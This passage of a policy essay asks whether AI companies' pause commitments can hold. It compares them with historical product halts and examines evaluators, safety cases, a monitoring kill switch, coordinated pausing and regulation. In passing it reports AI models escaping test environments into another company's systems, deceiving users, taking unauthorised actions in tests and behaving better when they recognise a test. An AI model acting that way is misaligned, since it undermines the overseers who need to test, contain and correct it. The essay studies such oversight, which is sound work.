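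On paper this is real stop authority, at least over releases. In practice, the board has struggled to overrule its chief executive. In November 2023 it fired Sam Altman, who returned within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Three directors focused on the safety of highly capable AI then lost their seats, as Fortune (2024) recounts. The board had accused Altman of not being candid with it and wasn't trying to stop a particular model, so this was not a direct test of its power to order a halt. But any later board knows that the staff can defeat a decision it had every legal right to make. (Staff can also push towards stopping, as Andrew Freedman suggested they did last summer.)

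At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead, though the board can replace the chief executive. Anthropic said in 2023 that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would eventually choose a majority of the board, but on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

Like the members of a data monitoring committee, the trustees have no money at stake. But the committee sees the raw counts of deaths, while the trust sees a risk report written by Anthropic, which it has to approve only in some cases. The trust therefore depends on Anthropic for information, somewhat as the FAA depended on Boeing for information about the MAX.

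Anthropic's ordinary staff can read the unredacted risk reports and report suspected violations anonymously, according to Williams and Freund. An outside reviewer also checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. These protections are worthwhile, but Thiokol's engineers and Boeing's Ed Pierson raised their concerns with senior people and still needed someone above them who was willing to stop. Williams and Freund also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments that don't depend on what competitors do.

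No American company currently needs outside approval to train a frontier model. The US government forced a withdrawal in June, and the European Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU, but these powers mainly apply to models that already exist. Political support for a slowdown in the United States also looks uncertain. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the White House has endorsed the competition between AI companies because it wants to keep the country's edge over China.

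### Pfizer, General Motors or a firm with one drug?

Google could stop building frontier models and live off its other businesses, as General Motors did after closing Cruise's robotaxi service, but OpenAI and Anthropic could not.

The comparison with Pfizer depends on what the AI company stops. A company that drops an unreleased model is in much the same position as Pfizer was with torcetrapib, because it loses future sales while an older product keeps bringing in money. Every voluntary halt at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 was of this kind. The only models they withdrew from customers were the two that Anthropic pulled because of a government order. A company that had to withdraw its main models would be more like Sarepta, which at first refused to stop shipping the drug behind nearly half its product sales.

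An AI company's halt also resembles Pfizer's less the longer it lasts. Lipitor still had several years of patent protection, so nobody else could sell it. A patent can't stop a competitor from releasing a better AI model, perhaps within months. A six-week halt might do an AI company little harm, but after a year customers could prefer competitors' models to everything it offers.

Some bills would also continue during a halt. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that includes Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power. A company that has promised to pay for chips can use them to serve customers while training stops, but only as long as customers still want its models.

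An AI company facing a long halt is most like a small drug firm with a single drug candidate. Those firms tended to push weak drugs into Phase II trials, especially when they had plenty of cash. So being rich won't necessarily make it easier for an AI company to stop.

There is some evidence on the other side. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work. Amodei answered Calvin with a list of choices that had cost Anthropic money, including adopting strict biological safeguards, refusing to sell to companies based in China and delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

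### If one company stops alone

The largest difference from the historical cases is rivalry. When Pfizer dropped torcetrapib, Roche and Merck carried on with drugs of the same type, but each drug had to get through its own large trials. Roche's didn't work, Merck's helped only slightly, and neither company brought its drug to market. An AI company that stops can't count on a competitor's similar model facing any such check.

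Some of the older cases had a milder version of this problem. DuPont began making PFOA when 3M stopped supplying it, and Clearview kept selling face recognition to the police after larger companies had restricted theirs. But the companies that left those markets probably didn't make the total harm much worse, even if they did little to reduce it.

Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause commitment implies that a careful company makes the world less safe if it stops alone. Calvin's list includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

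Whether this is right depends on whether the companies' risks add up or replace one another. Suppose two developers each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the other. If both continue, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 percent. If one stops, the chance falls to 10 percent, so stopping alone nearly halves the risk. With five such developers, one company's halt would cut the risk from 41 to 34 percent.

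Now suppose that only the first company to build an extremely powerful model matters, because that model shapes everything afterwards. A careful developer would have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster if it built the model first, and a careless one 15 percent. If each is equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 10 percent. If the careful developer stops, the careless one will be first and the risk rises to 15 percent.

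The harm from break-ins like those of 2026 adds up across companies, since each company's models can attack someone. Losing control of the first AI far beyond human ability might be closer to the second example. The argument also requires the company making it to be the careful one, and most companies probably believe they are.

Even without any rivals, stopping one activity may achieve little. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. The main reason is presumably that research continues during the delay, so the run starts later but with better methods. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. These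 figures come from a speculative model, but it seems right that a partial halt can gain much less time than it lasts.

### Replies to the argument from rivalry

A company that is three months ahead can stop for almost three months and still be first. Anthropic's current policy partly reflects this, because one of its remaining commitments to delay applies when it has a clear lead. But a company may not know how far ahead it is, and a lead of a few months would leave time for repairs like those of 2026 but not much more. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

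Rivals may also follow. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* within nine hours of its publication, as Berkowitz recounts. Altman also said OpenAI would copy Anthropic's plan to let in embedded evaluators, according to ABC News. Amodei says hiring can lead rivals to follow. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it.

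This seems more likely to spread evaluators or risk reports than long halts, because a company that keeps going can take customers from rivals that stop. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposals were just an attempt at regulatory capture (rules that protect established companies from competition) or an election-season stunt. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, so it has partly done what Sacks dared it to do.

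Companies did halt work in 2026 despite the competition. OpenAI interrupted training twice and dropped a model it had planned to launch within weeks, which shows that a company can sometimes stop alone. But these halts were short, and most dealt with problems that would have hurt the company too, such as more break-ins or a model that deceives its own users. They don't show what a company would do about a danger that fell mainly on other people while a competitor was about to overtake it.

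### How close is the likeness?

A halt of a few weeks to repair an unreleased model is fairly similar to the successful cases. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer used it, had other models to sell and gave up the release, much as Pfizer did with torcetrapib. In September the company had AI agents attack its repairs before it resumed training, a stricter test than the Comet got in March 1954.

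AI companies can also repair their models by changing software or training, as Boeing did with the MAX. They have acted earlier than most, since none of the AI halts came after a death, whereas six of the seven successful historical halts did. It may be unfair to expect equally good institutions already, because the first AI safety framework is only three years old, and monitoring committees took decades to become routine after a 1967 report proposed them.

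The resemblance is much weaker for the halts described in the strongest pause commitments, which could last for months and rest on disputed evidence while competitors carry on. When the evidence was disputed and stopping was expensive, Merck kept selling Vioxx and Boeing kept the MAX flying. DuPont had much less to lose, but it still refused to act until an outside panel reported. AI companies have no equivalent of that panel, or of a clean trial, to settle whether their next model is too dangerous to build. A halt can also count as successful even if it comes after the first injury, because the company can still prevent a second. Companies wrote their pause commitments partly to prevent catastrophes that might leave no such chance.

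## What could make a pause commitment hold?

AI companies and outside researchers have proposed several ways to make a company keep its promise to pause, most of which borrow from the older halts. Some would help outsiders see the danger more clearly, some would make a company prove its work is safe before continuing, and some would bind every developer at once so that nobody gains by carrying on.

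### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has begun to bring in the embedded evaluators Amodei promised in September 2026, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's Japanese report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

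Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic being able to veto them. Anthropic can still make METR remove confidential details, but METR can then disclose the removal and say whether its findings relied heavily on the missing material.

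This arrangement addresses the weakness that let Boeing control what the FAA knew about the 737 MAX. An evaluator who can open the original records doesn't have to rely on employees who may be afraid to report bad news.

Gyges objects that METR has too few people for the job. Anthropic searched about 481 million test records after the summer's break-ins. That is about 80 million for each of the six evaluators, who would have to rely on automated searches. Drug-trial committees are also small, but a statistician prepares a short table of deaths and heart attacks for them.

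A more serious limitation is that the evaluators can report a danger but can't stop the work. Anthropic could change this without waiting for a law by promising to pause whenever its evaluators report a certain kind of incident, and to resume only when they agree that the repair works. The Comet and Waymo's freeway cars did not get such a check.

### A monitoring committee for AI

An AI company could also set up a body like a drug trial's data monitoring committee. Its members would have no stake in the company. They would see unredacted test results, reports of security incidents and measurements of how much AI is speeding up research. An independent analyst would prepare the figures, and the committee would discuss them without company representatives present.

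The two sides would write the charter before training began. It would set the dates of the reviews and the results that would normally lead to a halt. Here are three limits they might fix in advance:

| Possible limit | Nearest medical case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into an outside system | A brain infection in a patient on Tysabri | Some harm has already happened |
| Unauthorised actions in tests rise by a set amount | More deaths among patients on torcetrapib | The model may behave better when it recognises a test |
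| AI speeds up research by a set factor | None | Estimates are too rough to separate 1.97 from 2 |

The first limit is the clearest because models that stay inside their test environments should never break into another company. One confirmed case would be enough to show that the limit had been crossed and, as with Tysabri, nobody would need a control group.

The second limit is harder to interpret, though it looks more scientific. Suppose an older model took unauthorised actions in 20 of 10,000 test tasks and a new one did so in 45. The difference of 25 has a standard deviation of about √65, or 8.1, so it is 3.1 standard deviations above zero. That is statistically stronger than the evidence that stopped torcetrapib.

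But the committee still wouldn't know which model was more dangerous, because the one that recognised more of the tests might have scored better for that reason alone. In a clinical trial, by contrast, a death counts the same whether or not the patient knows about the trial.

The comparison would also lack a neutral baseline, as in Merck's VIGOR trial. The company could dispute which model explained the difference, and a fault that both models share wouldn't show up.

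AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a similar but legally binding arrangement. Several outside organisations would get employee-level access and estimate each company's risk over a coming period. The government would average their estimates and require companies to stay below a limit. In the paper's example, each of three companies would be allowed a 1 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover every month. At that limit, the combined risk over 18 months would be about 42 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁴).

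That limit is far laxer than aviation standards, as the proposal acknowledges. The FAA allows a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The proposal assumes that racing ahead would be even more dangerous, with a 75 percent chance of takeover in the same example. The proposal's figures are illustrative, but they show how much would depend on the assessors' judgement.

AI Futures Project also expects companies to put pressure on the assessors, and warns that a government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it dislikes. A committee that the company appoints would avoid the risk of government punishment. It could only advise, but a company that ignored its advice would have to explain why after the next incident, as a drug company would.

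### Proving safety before continuing

Safety cases put the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used them long before AI companies did.

On September 28, while its training was stopped, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company said structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI is hard to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

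*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese account of OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training, describes how a training run is reviewed. The training team argues that it has trained the model to behave well, contained it securely and set up monitoring that would catch misbehaviour. Another employee then writes a dissent report on weaknesses in the argument, and the team has to answer it. The case goes to senior leaders, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can block the run.

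If someone later finds a flaw that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is supposed to activate a plan to pause every affected run. It is also supposed to give auditors enough access to check the argument. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, three days before it restarted training. The reviews before internal use and release followed in November.

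The written dissent could have helped the night before Challenger's launch, because the officials who gave final approval never heard that Thiokol's engineers had objected. The individual vetoes might not have helped, because all four of Thiokol's managers agreed to launch. OpenAI's reviewers are all senior employees of a company that wants to continue, so the procedure works only if at least one of them is willing to delay the company.

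A pause commitment also needs employees who feel free to write a harsh dissent. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October, had co-led its safety cases program. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had left colleagues "guessing where the line is". OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for speaking out.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, raises the more basic objection that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on loose judgement while under pressure to approve projects, and could officially approve a dangerous one. Westover also compares waiting for a failed safety case to braking only when the car nears a cliff.

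*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains part of the technical difficulty. A safety engineer first decides what belongs to the system and what conditions it will work in. This is fairly easy for a braking system but harder for an AI model. In July, OpenAI's models left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's computers, which a safety case for the test would probably have treated as out of reach.

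OpenAI's version partly addresses the objection that a pause would come too late, because it requires an argument before training continues and not just before release. It can't address the objection that the arguments are weak. It would be sensible to reject weak arguments, but a company that did so consistently might not be able to train its next model at all. The number of arguments OpenAI rejects would therefore be better evidence of whether its commitment holds than the number it writes.

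### Being able to stop and having to

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every use of a model in the company's research and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), monitoring software stops a job by sending its identification number to OpenAI's Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the system checks its permission and refuses. Temporarily stored permissions from earlier checks delay this refusal, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests until Control Room is working again.

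This is an improvement, since a company can't keep a promise to stop if it doesn't know which jobs are running. But someone still has to decide to stop, and nobody pressed the working stop button on the Boston escalator. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to clear a serious alert, about fifty times as long as the system needs to stop a run. Settling a dispute about whether the next model is too dangerous to build could take months.

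OpenAI has made some training stops automatic. A job stops if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet during training, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Under the September guidelines, training also pauses if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. These rules require stops that would otherwise be optional, but only for events that software can detect. OpenAI still decides whether to halt a whole program.

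Control Room could be more valuable if combined with an outside veto. A regulator could order a halt and check within a minute whether the output had stopped. The regulator would still need a way to find models running outside the system, including any stolen copies.

### Pausing together

A company may refuse to stop because it expects its rivals to carry on. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that developers should all stop related work when one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous capability. Their scheme has five steps:

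1. Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and developing similar models. It also stops releasing them, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
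4. The developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

In the weakest of four versions of a pause commitment, developers pause voluntarily and keep the pause because they fear public criticism. In the second, they sign an agreement. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

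Like the Montreal Protocol on CFCs, the scheme keeps a company that stops from simply losing its customers to a competitor. But a false alarm at one developer also stops the others. If five developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly failing a test, there is a 23 percent chance that all five will have to stop (1 − 0.95⁵). Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold for this reason, but one set too high would miss real dangers. They leave open where to set it and how similar two models must be for both to stop.

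A developer could also avoid a pause by testing its models less carefully. The risk is greatest under the voluntary version, where nobody checks the testing. A shared auditor would help because developers couldn't choose easy tests. Alaga and Schuett also suggest protecting whistleblowers and planning other uses for computers that would otherwise sit idle during a pause.

### The antitrust problem

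Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit production, because customers then pay more for less. CFC makers stood to gain billions of dollars when governments limited all of them at once. If AI companies privately agreed to delay their next models, they could keep charging for the old ones without fear that a rival would release a better one.

A good motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to pause together. The US National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. AI companies could argue that a short pause after a failed test is much narrower than a ban on price bidding, but they would be taking a legal risk.

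Alaga and Schuett suggest that an independent auditor or a regulator could pass on the warnings, which might avoid some of the problem. Companies can also ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement. The safest route is a law requiring everyone to pause, because the companies then don't need to agree on anything.

The legal obstacle remained in September 2026, when Amodei pointed to it. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for companies to act jointly and for governments to help them coordinate. It promised to later provide detailed proposals on pacing.

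OpenAI then proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would be of how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not say where the limit would be or what a company must do to pass. Until it does, the proposal is closer to DuPont's "reputable evidence" standard than to a stopping rule.

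### Laws that could stop or slow the work

The European Commission has the strongest legal power over frontier models so far. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the European Union and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That percentage equals about eleven days of sales. Losing the European market for longer than that would probably hurt a company more than the fine, as losing its permits hurt Cruise more than its fines did.

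It's doubtful whether these powers reach training and testing. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests. The companies can argue that the exemption applies, while the Commission could reply that a developer has to manage a model's risks throughout its life. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its European and Californian duties, applies mainly to models it has released. It covers models in internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

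California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives a pause commitment in the framework some legal force, which DuPont's newspaper advertisement never had. But the developer still writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law could even discourage strong promises, since a developer can be penalized for breaking them.

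No U.S. federal law limits the pace of AI development, but several proposals would. The five principles that Amodei set out in November include limits on speed, risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators.

AI Futures Project offers more specific rules, and some of them use quantities that inspectors could count, as the FAA counts the aircraft Boeing builds. The simplest would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would stop frontier training. A looser rule would reserve 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research, so any company that used this research to build a stronger model would also be helping its competitors.

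Another rule would ban companies from using any model for AI research until nine months after its training ended. That is about nineteen times as long as the wait Anthropic has imposed on itself. Auditors would need to recognise when a model was helping with AI research, which is harder than checking a date.

These rules have the same weakness as Boeing's production limit, which did not measure whether each aircraft was safe. A company could use its 5 percent for something reckless. A fixed share of computing power would also provide most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak. AI Futures Project would prefer to have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research, so it considers a limit on risk better in principle. Westover, writing for the same organisation, replies that the science of measuring risk isn't ready and that slowing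 down shouldn't wait for it.

### The cost of delay, and China

People could die if a pause delays medical advances. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

The disagreement depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and how many lives would be lost by delaying AI's benefits. As an example with invented numbers, suppose advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, and a pause delayed this by six months. The delay would lead to 5 million deaths that AI would have prevented. If the pause also reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people, it would on average save more lives than were lost as long as the reduction was greater than 1 in 1,600.

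Someone who thinks the danger is substantial, and that researchers would use six months well, should accept that trade easily. But the trade isn't worthwhile if the time achieves nothing, or if a less careful developer uses it to get ahead. So the main question is usually whether a pause would reduce the danger, and much of that argument concerns China.

American companies can't rely on Chinese companies to pause too, and an American law can't force them to. Westover thinks the United States leads by several months, and that this lead is larger than it looks because much Chinese progress builds on American work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have weaker models to imitate and fewer new methods to steal. A domestic pause would therefore also slow China somewhat, though we don't know by how much.

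This supports a pause of a few months better than one of several years. Chinese companies also do their own research, and would eventually catch up if American companies stopped extending their lead. Amodei therefore wants to keep limits on exports to China while seeking cooperation on safety. He welcomed White House steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

A hotline could help the United States and China respond to an accident, but it wouldn't let either country verify that the other had stopped training. Westover would seek an international ban on building more powerful AI until researchers know how to do it safely. If that failed, Westover would have the United States sabotage Chinese AI development to gain time. Sabotage would be a very dangerous way to extend a safety pause, because it could start a conflict between two nuclear powers.
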